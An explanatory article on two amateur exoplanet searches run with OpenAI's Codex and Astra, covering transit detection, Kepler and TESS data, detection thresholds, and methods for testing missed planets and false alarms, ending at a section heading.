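# Two amateur searches for exoplanets with OpenAI's Codex and Astra

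## How planets are found in starlight, and what OpenAI reported

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. The AI company OpenAI made two amateur searches for exoplanets public on 24 November 2026 in a post on its website, *Searching for distant planets with Astra*. Kevin Bond, an OpenAI engineer, used Codex, the company's coding agent, to search brightness measurements of about 100,000 stars from NASA's Kepler space telescope. Ethan Byrd, the founder of an email start-up, used the OpenAI model Astra on data for about 19 million stars, mainly from a newer NASA telescope, TESS (the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite). According to 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者借AI从海量恒星数据中筛出系外行星候选，仍需专业复核* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the post, Bond's program flagged more than 200 signals, ten of them from planets already confirmed. Bond singled out two of the others, and an astronomer at the SETI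 Institute, a research organisation in California, found the same two in a separate search. Byrd's first pass produced 49 candidates, and the strongest is now with TESS researchers for analysis. None of the new candidates is a confirmed planet, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026) also notes.

### The transit method

Planets give off very little visible light and their stars far outshine them, so astronomers mostly find planets through their effect on the star. In a transit, a planet passes in front of its star and dims it slightly for a few hours. The NASA Exoplanet Archive, a catalogue that NASA and the California Institute of Technology run, held 6,473 confirmed planets on 26 November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *アマチュア2人がAIで系外惑星の候補探し OpenAI公表、2件は専門家も同じ信号* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Astronomers had found 4,800 of them, about three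 quarters, by their transits, and 1,204 by radial velocity, a method that detects the small wobble a planet's gravity gives its star.

To look for transits, astronomers measure a star's brightness over and over and plot it against time. The plot is the star's light curve. A transiting planet leaves a shallow U-shaped dip in it, and if the dip comes back at equal intervals, the interval is the length of the planet's orbit. The transit depth, the fraction of the star's light that goes missing, depends on how much of the star's disc the planet covers:

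depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

The Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres and the Sun's about 695,700, a ratio of 0.00916. The square of that ratio, 0.000084, is the fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth would block for a distant observer in line with its orbit. The observer would see this dip of 84 parts per million (ppm) once a year, for at most 12.6 hours according to *How to Characterize Habitable Worlds and Signs of Life* (2019). Jupiter, about a tenth as wide as the Sun, would block about 1 per cent.

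Small planets are easier to find around small stars. If the Earth crossed a star half as wide as the Sun, it would block four times as large a share of the light, about 336 ppm. But the formula gives the planet's size only relative to the star's, so any error in the star's radius causes the same percentage error in the planet's. The formula also treats the star as an evenly bright disc. Real stars look brighter in the middle than at the edge, so a planet that crosses the middle blocks more light than the formula predicts. Heller (2019), in *Analytic solutions to the maximum and average exoplanet transit depth*, calculated that this deepens transits by roughly 20 per cent for Sun-like stars, which would raise the Earth's 84 ppm to about 100, and by about 30 per cent for cooler stars.

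Most planets never pass in front of their stars as seen from the Earth, because a transit requires an orbit that is almost edge-on to us. *Lecture notes on the formation and early evolution of planetary systems* gives the chance as about 0.5 per cent for a planet like the Earth. Even if every Sun-like star had such a planet, a survey would have to follow about 200 of those stars to find one transit. The chance is higher for planets closer to their stars, reaching about 5 per cent at a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Transit surveys therefore follow very large numbers of stars, and the planets they find tend to have short orbits.

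### From a light curve to a signal

An Earth-sized dip is invisible in the raw data. *Kepler Data Validation I* (Twicken, Catanzarite and colleagues, 2018) puts Kepler's noise at 30 ppm, averaged over 6.5 hours, for a Sun-like star of the 12th magnitude, which is far too faint for the naked eye. If the errors are independent, single half-hour measurements scatter by about 110 ppm, more than the depth of the dip. A search program therefore has to combine many measurements from many transits, without knowing when the transits happen or whether there are any.

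Searchers first flatten the light curve, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the slow changes in brightness and dividing it out. Some of these changes come from the star, for instance as dark spots turn into and out of view, and others come from the telescope when its temperature or pointing changes. The fitted curve has to be stiff, since one that bends within a few hours will follow the transits and erase them. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in the First Twelve Quarters of Kepler* (Tenenbaum, Jenkins and colleagues, 2012) reported a related problem in the Kepler team's software. An early version matched each star's brightness against engineering readings from the spacecraft and subtracted whatever fitted. This sometimes removed real changes in the star that matched only by chance, and it could add new wiggles on the time scale of a transit. The team switched to using trends that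 many stars share. It also wrote a repair for cosmic-ray hits, which can lower a pixel's sensitivity by about 1 per cent for hours or days and are easily mistaken for transits in an automated search.

Next comes folding. The program picks a trial period, say ten days, cuts the light curve into ten-day lengths and lays them on top of one another. If a planet does go round every ten days, all its dips land in the same place and the noise around them averages down. At a wrong period the dips spread out and disappear. The program therefore has to try every plausible period, in very fine steps. *A Multi-Year Search For Transits Of Proxima Centauri. II* (2019) contains a rule of thumb for the step, in terms of frequency (one divided by the period):

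step = q / 4T

Here q is the shortest expected transit, as a fraction of the orbit, and T is the length of the data. With this step, the transit times predicted by two neighbouring trial periods drift apart by only a quarter of a transit over the whole data set, so the search won't miss a planet whose period lies between them. For four years of data, periods from 1 to 400 days and the Proxima search's q of 0.017, the rule gives about 340,000 trial periods for each star. Planets on long orbits need an even finer grid because they spend a smaller fraction of their time in transit.

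At each trial period the program fits a box-shaped dip to the folded curve. This method, box least squares, goes back to Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh (2002), in *A box-fitting algorithm in the search for periodic transits*. The model has only two levels of brightness, a high one outside the transit and a low one inside. The program slides the low stretch along the curve, tries different widths, and keeps the box that leaves the smallest squared differences between model and data. That is the same as finding the box with the highest score:

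score = √( s² / (r (1 − r)) )

In this formula, s is the weighted sum of the brightness values inside the box, measured relative to the star's average, and r is the share of the total weight that falls inside the box. Noisier measurements carry less weight. Each trial period gets the score of its best box, and a planet appears as a spike in a plot of score against period. Spikes also appear at simple fractions and multiples of the true period, such as 5 and 20 days for a planet with a 10-day orbit, so a program that picks the highest spike can be wrong by a factor of two.

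The strength of a dip then comes down to depth, noise and the amount of data:

signal-to-noise ratio = (depth / noise of one measurement) × √(number of measurements in transit)

The square root is there because averaging n independent measurements reduces their noise by a factor of √n. Tenenbaum and colleagues gave an example using whole transits instead of single measurements. If the noise over one transit is 50 ppm and the star shows four dips of 250 ppm each, the ratio is 250/50 × √4 = 10. Astronomers call this a 10-sigma signal, where sigma is the typical error that noise alone would cause. In simulations, Kovács and colleagues found that a dip becomes a significant detection at about 6 sigma. But they tested one light curve at a time, and they noted that false peaks become more likely as the number of trial periods increases.

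### Why the threshold is so high

In most sciences a 5-sigma result is very strong evidence. The Kepler team set its limit at 7.1 sigma and also required at least three transits, because a survey runs so many tests that chance alone produces many extreme results. Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Transiting Exoplanet Yields for the Roman Galactic Bulge Time Domain Survey*, retraced the reasoning behind the 7.1-sigma limit. The mission expected to observe about 100,000 stars. Trying all periods, starting times and durations on one star amounts to about 17 million independent tests, or 1.7 trillion for the whole survey. The team would accept one false alarm from pure noise across the survey, so each test could have a false-alarm probability of at most 1 in 1.7 trillion.

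For noise that follows the bell curve, that probability corresponds to 7.1 sigma. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Mission Data* (2015) gives it as 6.28 × 10⁻¹³, and multiplying that by 1.7 trillion gives about one false alarm. With a limit of 6 sigma, the same survey would produce about 1,700 false alarms, and with 5 sigma, nearly half a million. The bell curve falls off so steeply that a much bigger survey needs only a slightly higher limit. For NASA's Roman telescope, with a thousand times as many stars, Wilson and colleagues arrived at 8.0 sigma.

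With a higher limit, a search misses more planets. Tenenbaum and colleagues described 7.1 sigma as a balance between missed planets and false alarms. At that limit, Kepler had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an Earth-sized planet that crossed a 12th-magnitude Sun-like star four times.

The calculation assumes well-behaved noise, which Kepler's data did not have. In the first three years of data, 115,645 of the 192,313 stars that Tenenbaum and colleagues searched (60 per cent) had at least one combination of period and starting time above 7.1 sigma. In theory, there should have been about one false alarm. This is partly because the ratio adds up dips whether or not they match. Four dips of 20, 30, 50 and 900 ppm score the same 10 sigma as four equal dips of 250 ppm, though no planet could cause the unequal ones. After further tests for equal depth and consistent shape, 11,087 stars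 remained. The final Kepler search, described in *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (2016), deliberately favoured catching planets over avoiding false alarms and ended with 34,032 signals. The catalogue that followed had 4,034 planet candidates, as Twicken and colleagues noted, or about one for every eight signals.

So a signal a little above the limit is weak evidence, whoever finds it. *An Independent Search for Small Long-period Planets in Kepler data* (2025) reports that even at 8 sigma it is hard to be sure of a planet, because many background events reach the same score. *Science Merit Function for the KEPLER Mission* (2020) records that astronomers often used telescope time to follow up only much stronger detections. Some false alarms are noise, and others are real dips with another cause, such as two stars that eclipse each other.

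### Kepler and TESS

Kepler went into orbit around the Sun on 6 March 2009. From 12 May 2009 to 12 May 2013 it pointed almost continuously at one patch of sky, about 115 square degrees or 1/360 of the whole. It measured the brightness of roughly 170,000 stars every 29.4 minutes, and covered about 200,000 over the four years. The telescope could not send all its images to Earth. It stored only the pixels around stars the team had chosen beforehand, 32 per star on average (*Kepler Eclipsing Binary Stars. I*, 2010). Other stars happened to lie in those cut-outs, and Martínez-Palomera, Hedges and Dotson later extracted light curves for 406,548 of them (*Kepler Bonus*, 2023).

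Kepler was good at measuring brightness steadily, but its images were fairly blurred. Each pixel covered 3.98 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and a star's light spread over a spot 3 to 7.5 pixels wide, according to *Kepler Mission Design, Realized Photometric Performance, and Early Science* (2010). Light from stars that appear close together in the sky therefore mixes, and it can be unclear which star dimmed.

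The planners had hoped for noise of 20 ppm over 6.5 hours, but Kepler achieved 30. For a planet like the Earth whose transit lasts 6.5 hours, each transit at 20 ppm contributes 84/20 = 4.2 sigma, and three transits just clear the limit of 7.1. At 30 ppm each contributes 2.8 sigma, so the planet needs seven transits, which means at least six years of data. NASA extended the mission to make up for the extra noise, but in 2013 the second of the four reaction wheels that held the telescope steady failed. Twicken and colleagues wrote that Kepler never reached its intended sensitivity. NASA went on using the telescope on other fields, with less precision, until the fuel ran out in 2018. 日本時事新聞 counted 2,787 planets from Kepler among the confirmed planets in the archive in late November 2026.

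TESS covers much more sky than Kepler did but cannot see stars as faint. It has been in space since April 2018 and, as Lab Manager's *Astronomers Discover Planets in NASA Kepler's Final Days of Observations* mentions, uses the same transit method over large areas of sky. Its four cameras have openings about 10 centimetres wide, compared with Kepler's 95. Together they cover a strip 24 degrees by 96, about twenty times Kepler's field, for some 27 days before the spacecraft turns to the next strip. Strips overlap near two opposite points of the sky, and stars there get up to about a year of nearly continuous coverage. During a single 27-day run, a planet can transit three times only if its orbit is shorter than about two weeks. Each pixel is 21 arcseconds wide and takes in about 28 times as much sky as one of Kepler's, so blending is correspondingly worse. TESS sends down complete images as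 well as cut-outs, so anyone can extract a light curve for any star bright enough to measure, and a search can cover millions of stars. The archive listed 1,027 confirmed planets discovered by TESS.

NASA puts the data from both missions in a public archive, the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes. Geert Barentsen, who worked in Kepler's office for outside observers, recalled in an article from BAERI, a California research institute, that many people who weren't on the science team had made real contributions with Kepler data. He linked that experience to the way TESS released its data. Twicken and colleagues note that the Kepler pipeline's code is also public, on GitHub. Kevin Murphy, NASA's chief science data officer, argued in January 2026 that shared tools let other researchers replicate a result and build on it.

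### Codex, Astra and the programming

Codex is a coding agent. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Codex writes a program, runs it, reads the results or error messages and revises the code. Astra is a general-purpose AI model that can also write software, and Byrd chose it after trying several models. Neither is a detector trained specifically to recognise planets.

Such tools are useful here because a transit search is largely a software project. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said that programming is half the work of picking faint, repeating dips out of thousands of light curves. The formulas above take a few lines of code each. Most of the work is downloading the files, joining stretches of data from different parts of the detector, bridging gaps and choosing how heavily to smooth the data. In the first three years of Kepler data, 3,824 of 51,412 half-hour intervals held no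 science measurements, according to Tenenbaum and colleagues.

Speed is another programming problem. A full Kepler light curve has around 70,000 points, so folding 100,000 such curves at 340,000 trial periods each means handling about 2.4 million billion points. At a billion points a second, a processor would need four weeks for the folding alone, before fitting any boxes. Kovács and colleagues recommended sorting the folded points into bins and fitting the box to the bins. This saves a lot of time but can blur a short transit if the bins are too wide. Someone has to choose the bin width, make many similar decisions, and test whether the search still finds planets.

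Bond and Byrd both used search methods that astronomers had already published, 凤凰网 reported. The AI read about the methods, wrote code to apply them, ran it on the light curves and picked out the few that deserved a closer look. This saved Bond and Byrd labour, but both already worked in software, so their results are little evidence of how far an amateur who cannot program would get. Anyone who wants to repeat Byrd's search will also have to guess which version of Astra it used. 日本時事新聞 noted that OpenAI did not specify the version, and a new one, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out only a week before the post.

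## Kevin Bond's search of Kepler data with Codex

Kevin Bond became interested in astronomy by photographing the night sky, according to 日本時事新聞. He is an engineer at OpenAI, so the company's post describes an employee using one of its own products.

Bond first had Codex compare published methods for finding transits. Codex combined them into a single program and tested whether changes to the code improved the search. The program then searched the light curves of about 100,000 Kepler stars using two AI agents. One picked out promising signals, and the other examined them more closely.

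Comparing methods is itself a research problem, because the steps of a search affect one another. For example, some search methods are better than others at detecting transits that the smoothing has distorted. *Detecting Transiting Exoplanets In Simulated PLATO data* (2026) reports a comparison by professionals, who tested filters and search algorithms to recommend the best practice for PLATO, a European planet-hunting mission. They used simulated data, so they already knew where the planets were.

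Splitting the search between two agents also makes sense. A first pass through 100,000 light curves can't spend long on each, so designers usually have it keep anything plausible and leave the slower checks for later. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first agent keeps 95 per cent of the planets and 1 per cent of everything else, and that the second keeps 90 per cent of the planets it receives and 10 per cent of the rest. Together they keep about 86 per cent of the planets and 0.1 per cent of everything else. This assumes that the two agents' mistakes are unrelated. If both run on the same model and look at the same light curve, an artefact that passes the first check may well pass the second, and the second check then removes much less.

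### What Bond decided and what Codex did

Press reports broadly agree that Bond set the goal and divided the work between the two agents, while Codex compared the methods, wrote the program and tested the revisions. Known planets in the results convinced Bond that the program could recognise the kind of signal he wanted, and he wrote to an astronomer at the SETI Institute. Faisal (2026), in *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra*, gives the AI a larger role, saying that Bond and Byrd described the goal and the AI wrote, tested and refined the software and ran the first checks.

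The reports do not say whether Bond or Codex chose the 100,000 stars, decided how strong a dip had to be to count as a signal, or picked two stars out of more than 200 signals, though these decisions matter a great deal to the result. They also do not say whether the agents judged plots of the light curves or only ran numerical tests and collected the output. If the agents judged plots, the search would be harder to repeat, because a language model's verdict can change from one run to the next, while numerical tests give the same answer every time.

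It is also unclear how Codex judged whether a change improved the code. If it counted the known planets the program found, Bond could not fairly use the same planets as evidence that the program worked, because Codex would already have adjusted the code to find them. The usual remedy is to set some known planets aside at the start and test the program on them only once the code is final.

The language model raises a similar problem. The catalogues of Kepler's planets have been public for years and are probably in such models' training data. An agent that sees a star's catalogue number next to its light curve could in principle recognise a famous planet instead of detecting it. Hiding the numbers would prevent this. There is no sign that it happened in Bond's search, but the possibility is a reason to prefer tests with planets that appear in no catalogue.

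### The Kepler bonus light curves

Bond's stars may not have been among Kepler's original targets. Vishal Gajjar, the SETI Institute astronomer who found the two highlighted signals in his own search, commented in the post that Bond's work shows how citizen scientists with AI can help explore the Kepler Bonus catalogue. According to 日本時事新聞, this catalogue covers stars outside Kepler's original target list.

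According to Martínez-Palomera and colleagues, the Kepler team chose its original list from about half a million stars brighter than 16th magnitude. For each star, it estimated the smallest planet that the telescope could detect in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water. It ranked the stars by this estimate, the number of transits it could expect, the star's brightness and the crowding around it, then took those at the top. About half of the chosen stars resembled the Sun. Hundreds of thousands of other stars in the pixel cut-outs had never been systematically analyzed.

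To extract their light curves, the group collected 204,933 files of pixel cut-outs and compared them with the third data release of Gaia, a European spacecraft that measures the positions of stars precisely. Gaia lists about 1.4 million stars brighter than magnitude 19 in and around the cut-outs. The group left out stars more than 4 arcseconds (about one pixel) beyond the edge of a cut-out, and stars bright enough to saturate the detector. Where two stars lay within 1 arcsecond of each other, it kept only the brighter one. That left 606,900 stars, of which 200,352 were Kepler targets that already had light curves and 406,548 were new background sources.

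The Kepler pipeline measures a star by adding up the light in a fixed group of pixels, which works badly if a neighbour's light falls into the same pixels. The bonus light curves come from a method that treats many stars at once. Because Gaia supplies the positions, and because the telescope blurs every star in a similar way, the group could work out what share of each star's light should land in each pixel. The brightness of a pixel is then a simple sum:

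pixel = background + Σ (brightness of star × share of its light in this pixel)

The group worked through the data in batches of about 200 neighbouring cut-outs, each batch containing roughly 5,000 pixels and 400 stars. At each moment, a batch gives about 5,000 equations for 400 unknown star brightnesses, and a computer can quickly find the brightnesses that fit best. In the model, the stars can all shift together as the spacecraft moves, and each can brighten or fade, but none can move relative to the others. The group also let the shape of the blur change slightly over time to account for the telescope's motion and changes in its optics.

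Before this step, the group had to remove a fault called the rolling band, a strip of false extra light that moves across the detector as the temperature changes. The strip adds only about 20 counts to a pixel, but over many pixels this can spoil the measurement of a quiet star. The group estimated this extra light from pixels with no star nearby and subtracted it. Because this correction can change every two hours, fitting it to the star's own light would have erased transits, and using empty pixels avoids this.

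Separating stars in this way can show which star dimmed. The group used it to trace one signal, which the Kepler team had already classed as a false positive, to its true source. It also corrects the measured depth of a transit. If a star supplies only half of the light in its pixels, a 1,000 ppm transit looks like one of 500 ppm, and the planet seems about 30 per cent smaller than it is. However, two stars less than 1 arcsecond apart still share one light curve, and such a close pair can make an eclipse look like the transit of a small planet.

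The group reports noise below 100 ppm for stars brighter than Gaia magnitude 16. If that figure applies to 6.5 hours of data, as Kepler's own noise figure does, an Earth-sized planet crossing a Sun-like star would produce a signal of only 0.84 sigma in each transit. Reaching Kepler's 7.1-sigma limit would require 72 transits, which fit into four years of data only if the orbit is shorter than about 20 days. A planet three times as wide makes a dip nine times as deep, which would stand out in a single transit. Many of the background stars are fainter than magnitude 16 and have noisier light curves, so a search of them should mostly find planets much larger than Earth or planets orbiting small stars.

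### Did Bond use them?

Gajjar's comment suggests that he did, although no press report directly gives the source of the 100,000 light curves. Two other facts also suggest this.

Neither highlighted star is on Kepler's own list of objects of interest, according to Faisal. The Kepler pipeline repeatedly searched its targets for repeating dips in brightness, so a clear signal from a target should be on that list. Background stars had no light curves for the pipeline to search. The two stars' KIC numbers do not show whether they were targets, because the Kepler Input Catalog is far larger than the list of targets. It has about 13.2 million entries, according to 송 (2026) in *코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*.

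The other is the small number of known planets among the signals. Kepler discovered 2,787 confirmed planets among about 200,000 targets. A random 100,000 of those targets would have about 1,400 known planets, but Bond's program flagged only ten. Either the program missed more than 99 per cent of them, or Bond removed most known planets beforehand, or most of his stars were not Kepler targets. The last explanation is the simplest. Few confirmed planets belong to background stars, because hardly anyone had searched them.

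So Bond probably searched the bonus light curves, or a set made up mostly of them. In that case, the 100,000 stars he searched make up at most a quarter of the new background sources, and other amateurs could search the rest. The light curves and the code that produced them are public.

### The years of the data

Some reports, including 凤凰网's, date Bond's data to 2009–2018, and 송 takes the same dates from the website Interesting Engineering. Those are the years Kepler operated, but after the wheel failure of 2013 it watched other stars. Physics Today's *Plucking exoplanets out of noisy Kepler data* (2021) recounts that this second mission, K2, covered fields along the ecliptic, the Sun's path across the sky.

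Both of Bond's highlighted stars are in the original field, so Kepler's data on them end in May 2013. KIC 5689121 is in Lyra, far north of the ecliptic, and both stars have numbers from the Kepler Input Catalog. NASA notes that stars in the K2 fields normally have numbers from the Ecliptic Plane Input Catalog instead. The bonus light curves also come only from the original field, which Kepler observed in 17 stretches of up to 93 days. Some accounts shorten the total observing period to three and a half years, the planned length of the primary mission.

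Someone who relied on a period of nine and a half years instead of four would overestimate the strength of a repeating dip by about half. A planet makes more than twice as many transits in the longer period, and the strength of a signal increases with the square root of the number of transits.

### What the ten known planets prove

Ten of the 200-odd signals Bond's program found were known planets. Finding known planets again is called a recovery test, and it shows that the program as a whole works: the files are in the right order, the smoothing does not erase every transit, and the search can find a true period. With a serious bug in any of these steps, the program would probably have found none of the ten.

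The result does not show how many planets the program missed, because the reports do not give the number of confirmed planets among the 100,000 stars. The 10 it found would be 83 per cent of the total if there were 12, but only 10 per cent if there were 100. Even if the total were known, the program's true success rate would be uncertain with so few planets. For 10 out of 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 52 to 98 per cent.

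Known planets are also an easy test because earlier searches already found them. They tend to have deep or frequent transits, or to orbit quiet stars. A program can recover nearly all of them and still miss most of the weaker signals, where new planets are likely to be found.

*ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars as Ground Truth* (2026), which introduces a software package for vetting, describes a more reliable recovery test. It uses Kepler's stars to check a search of TESS data. Kepler observed these stars for years with a bigger telescope, so astronomers already know most of the short-period planets that a TESS search could find there. They can therefore count the planets the search misses as well as those it finds.

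Recovering the ten known planets shows even less about how many of the other signals are false. A program that flagged all 100,000 stars would also recover every known planet, but its results would be useless. The technology news site Tech Times raised this objection to Bond's search and noted that OpenAI's post gives no false-positive rate.

The missing false-positive rate matters because planets with visible transits are rare, so even a low rate could account for nearly everything the program found. If the program wrongly flagged one star in 500, it would produce 200 false signals from 100,000 stars, as many as Bond's entire list.

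Other searches suggest that most such signals are false. The final Kepler search produced about eight signals for every planet candidate. Wanderers, a volunteer project that uses AI agents to check signals in TESS data, had searched 1,998 stars by the end of November 2026. After setting aside known planets, it found 23 strong repeating signals and ruled out all of them. That result is still consistent with up to about 12 per cent of such signals being real planets. Neither figure applies directly to Bond's list, because the data and the checks were different. His program also flagged only one signal for every 500 stars, while the final Kepler search flagged about one for every six. The difference could be due to careful checking, poor sensitivity or the faintness of his stars.

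### How astronomers measure missed planets

Anyone who lets an agent rewrite its own code needs a test with a known answer. OpenAI's *How an astrophysicist uses Codex to help simulate black holes* (2026) describes an example from another part of astronomy. Chi-kwan Chan, a researcher at the University of Arizona, uses Codex to refine and test algorithms that simulate how electrons and ions move around a black hole. Many of the algorithms Codex proposed failed, and Chan decided which to keep by testing them against known solutions. There are many such solutions in physics. For example, an electron in a uniform magnetic field moves in a circle or a spiral that a student can work out with pen and paper, so a program that gets the path wrong can be rejected however convincing its code looks.

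Nobody knows all the planets in real light curves, so astronomers test a search by adding artificial ones. They choose a planet's size and orbit, calculate the transits it would cause, and lower the star's measured brightness to match. Then they run the whole search on the altered light curves. The share of injected planets it finds is called the completeness. Since the rest of the light curve is real, the search has to find the artificial transits among real starspots, gaps and instrument faults.

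Astronomers can inject thousands of planets, so the margin of error is small. With 1,000 injections and a completeness of 80 per cent, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. They can also measure completeness separately for large and small planets, or for short and long orbits. Injected planets also cannot have appeared in a language model's training data.

Adding artificial transits to a finished light curve tests only the flattening and the search, while adding them to the raw pixels also tests the extraction of the light curve. The pixel test would be more informative for the bonus stars, since their light curves depend on separating each star from its neighbours. If the extraction assigned part of a transit to the wrong star, a test on finished light curves would not reveal the error.

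Completeness alone can mislead an agent trying to improve a program. The easiest way to find more injected planets is to lower the detection limit, but that also produces more false alarms from noise. A fair comparison of two versions therefore measures which one finds more injected planets at the same number of false alarms.

### How they measure false alarms

To count false alarms, astronomers need data with realistic noise but no planets. One way to get such data is to turn the light curves upside down. Every dip becomes a bump, so real transits no longer look like transits, but random noise looks much the same. Nearly everything the search flags in the inverted data must therefore be a false alarm. If Bond's program flagged 150 signals in the inverted light curves of the same 100,000 stars, roughly 150 of his 200 would probably be noise or instrument faults.

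Inversion works less well for faults that change brightness in only one direction. A cosmic-ray hit, for example, lowers a pixel's brightness. Inversion turns this dip into a bump, which the search ignores, so the inverted data contain too few false alarms of this type.

Astronomers solve this problem by cutting the light curves into long blocks and scrambling their order. The dips remain, but a real planet's transits no longer come at equal intervals. Faults in one part of the detector need special care because they can imitate a planet with an orbit of about a year. Kepler turned by 90 degrees after each 93-day quarter, so a star returned to the same part of the detector every four quarters, or 372 days. Astronomers can reorder whole years of data to preserve this yearly pattern while breaking up the regular transits of most planets.

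Neither test says anything about eclipsing binaries and other objects that cause real, regular dips. Astronomers have to rule those out in other ways.

### The example of Kepler's final catalogue

The Kepler team used all three techniques for its last catalogue, DR25, which Susan Thompson and colleagues published in 2018. A program called the Robovetter sorted the signals from the final search into planet candidates and false positives. Earlier catalogues had relied partly on people looking at plots. Because the sorting was now fully automatic, the team could apply the same rules to real, injected, inverted and scrambled data and measure the program's mistakes.

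For orbits shorter than 100 days, the Robovetter kept more than 85 per cent of the injected planets that the search had detected. More than 98 per cent of the candidates in this range were reliable, meaning that noise or instrument faults had not caused them. For weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days around stars broadly like the Sun, the Robovetter kept 76.7 per cent of the detected injected planets, and only 50.5 per cent of the candidates were reliable, even after four years of observation and a decade of work by a professional team.

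The 85 and 76.7 per cent figures cover only the vetting step and exclude planets that the search never detected. If a search detects 80 per cent of a certain kind of planet and the vetting keeps 76.7 per cent of those, the catalogue contains only 61 per cent of all such planets.

The team worked out reliability from the share E of artificial false alarms that the Robovetter correctly rejected:

reliability = 1 − (rejected signals / accepted signals) × (1 − E) / E

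To see how the formula works, suppose a program rejects 1,000 signals and accepts 50, and tests on inverted and scrambled data show that it catches 98 per cent of false alarms. The 1,000 rejected signals are then 98 per cent of all the false alarms, which must number about 1,020. About 20 of the 50 accepted signals are therefore false alarms, which leaves a reliability of about 59 per cent. If the program caught only 95 per cent, it would have missed about 53 false alarms, more than enough to account for all 50 accepted signals. A small change in E can therefore determine whether a catalogue is useful or worthless, and nobody can guess E that precisely without measuring it.

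Bond could run most of these tests on his own program without a telescope. Searching inverted light curves would take about as much computing time as the first search and little extra work. Adding artificial transits would take some more programming, which Codex is well suited to do. If Bond chose the two stars by eye, that choice is harder to check. He would have to go through a mixture of real and artificial signals without knowing which were which, then count how often he picked an artificial one.

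## The two Kepler signals and the SETI Institute check

The first of Bond's two stars, KIC 5689121, is in the constellation Lyra. It is cooler than the Sun, about half as wide, and dims every 13.8 days. If a planet causes the dips, it is about 2.4 times as wide as the Earth, and no planet in the solar system is between the Earth and Neptune in size. The second star, KIC 6691030, is fainter and is in the northern sky. It dims every 4.8 days, and 日本時事新聞 describes the dimming as consistent with a planet smaller than Neptune. Press reports do not give the second star's size, so only the first signal can be analyzed in detail.

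### What the numbers imply for KIC 5689121

Half the Sun's radius is 347,850 kilometres, and 2.4 times the Earth's is about 15,290. The transit depth follows from the two:

depth = (15,290 / 347,850)² = 0.0019

That is 0.19 per cent, or about 1,930 ppm, roughly 23 times the dip the Earth would cause crossing the Sun. A cool star's disc is brighter in the middle, which deepens the dip by about 30 per cent when a planet crosses the centre, so a planet of this size would cause a dip of about 0.25 per cent there. It is unclear whether the published size allows for this. If it doesn't, the planet would be nearer 2.1 Earth diameters.

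The size of the orbit depends on the star's mass, which the press reports also leave out. Small stars of this width usually have about half the Sun's mass. With that assumption, and a circular orbit, Kepler's third law gives the distance:

distance³ = star's mass × period²

Here the distance is in units of the Earth–Sun distance, the mass in solar masses and the period in years. A period of 13.8 days is 0.0378 years, so the distance is 0.089, or 13.4 million kilometres. Mercury orbits the Sun at more than four times that distance. Because the star is dim, the planet would be heated less than one equally close to the Sun. If the star's surface is about 3,700 kelvin, a typical temperature for its size, the planet receives roughly five times as much light as the Earth does.

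The planet has to move at about 254,000 kilometres an hour to complete this orbit in 13.8 days. At that speed it would cross the middle of the star in about 2.7 hours, long enough for Kepler to take five or six of its half-hour measurements. A crossing nearer the star's edge would take less time.

The chance that a planet in such an orbit transits, as seen from Earth, is the star's radius divided by the planet's distance from the star, or about 2.6 per cent. Bond searched about 100,000 stars, so this low chance doesn't count against the signal.

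### How many transits Kepler could have recorded

Kepler watched this field for four years (1,461 days), long enough for about 106 orbits of 13.8 days or 304 of 4.8 days. Gaps in the data took up about 7 per cent of the first three years. If the rest of the mission was similar, Kepler recorded roughly 98 transits at the longer period and 282 at the shorter.

Those are upper estimates because, as *Search for exocomets transits in Kepler light curves* (2025) notes, Kepler did not observe every star for the whole mission. The problem is worse for background stars, which can fall half outside the stored pixels in one quarter and inside them in the next as the pointing or cut-out size changes. Martínez-Palomera and colleagues joined only quarters in which the pixels caught at least half of a star's light. If KIC 5689121 met that threshold in only four quarters, about 25 transits are left.

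How far to trust the signal depends on the number of transits and on the star's brightness, which the press reports don't give. If the star were bright enough for a noise level of 100 ppm over six hours, the noise over 2.7 hours would be about 150 ppm. A single transit would then reach 13 sigma, and all 98 together about 128 sigma. If the noise were 18 times higher, the signal would still just pass Kepler's 7.1-sigma limit. TechRepublic calls the signal faint, but without a published signal-to-noise ratio, it could be anywhere from marginal to very strong.

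### If the star is a different size

Any percentage error in the star's radius causes the same percentage error in the planet's radius. An error in the depth has a smaller effect because the planet's radius depends on the square root of the depth. A 10 per cent error in the depth changes the radius by about 5 per cent.

Astronomers usually work out a star's radius from its brightness, distance and temperature. For a given total output of light, the radius is inversely proportional to the square of the temperature, so a temperature estimate that is 5 per cent too low makes the estimated radii of the star and its planet about 10 per cent too large. The table shows what the same 0.19 per cent dip would mean around other stars. It assumes that the mass and radius of each of the first three stars are equal in solar units, and that the giant has the Sun's mass.

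| Star's radius (Sun = 1) | Transiting object's diameter (Earth = 1) | Longest transit, circular orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 hours |
| 1 (Sun-like) | 4.8 | 4.4 hours |
| 10 (a giant) | 48 | about 45 hours |

In the last row, the object would be more than four times as wide as Jupiter and would have to be a small star. This case is worth ruling out because cool giants and cool dwarfs can be confused when the distance is poorly known. The length of the dip helps indicate the size of the host star. A five-hour dip would be too long for a star half as wide as the Sun, unless the orbit is far from circular. A two-hour dip would fit such a star, but it could also come from a planet crossing near the edge of a larger one. Bond must have a measured duration, because any box-fitting search produces one, but the press has not reported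 it.

### Why Kepler's list might not include them

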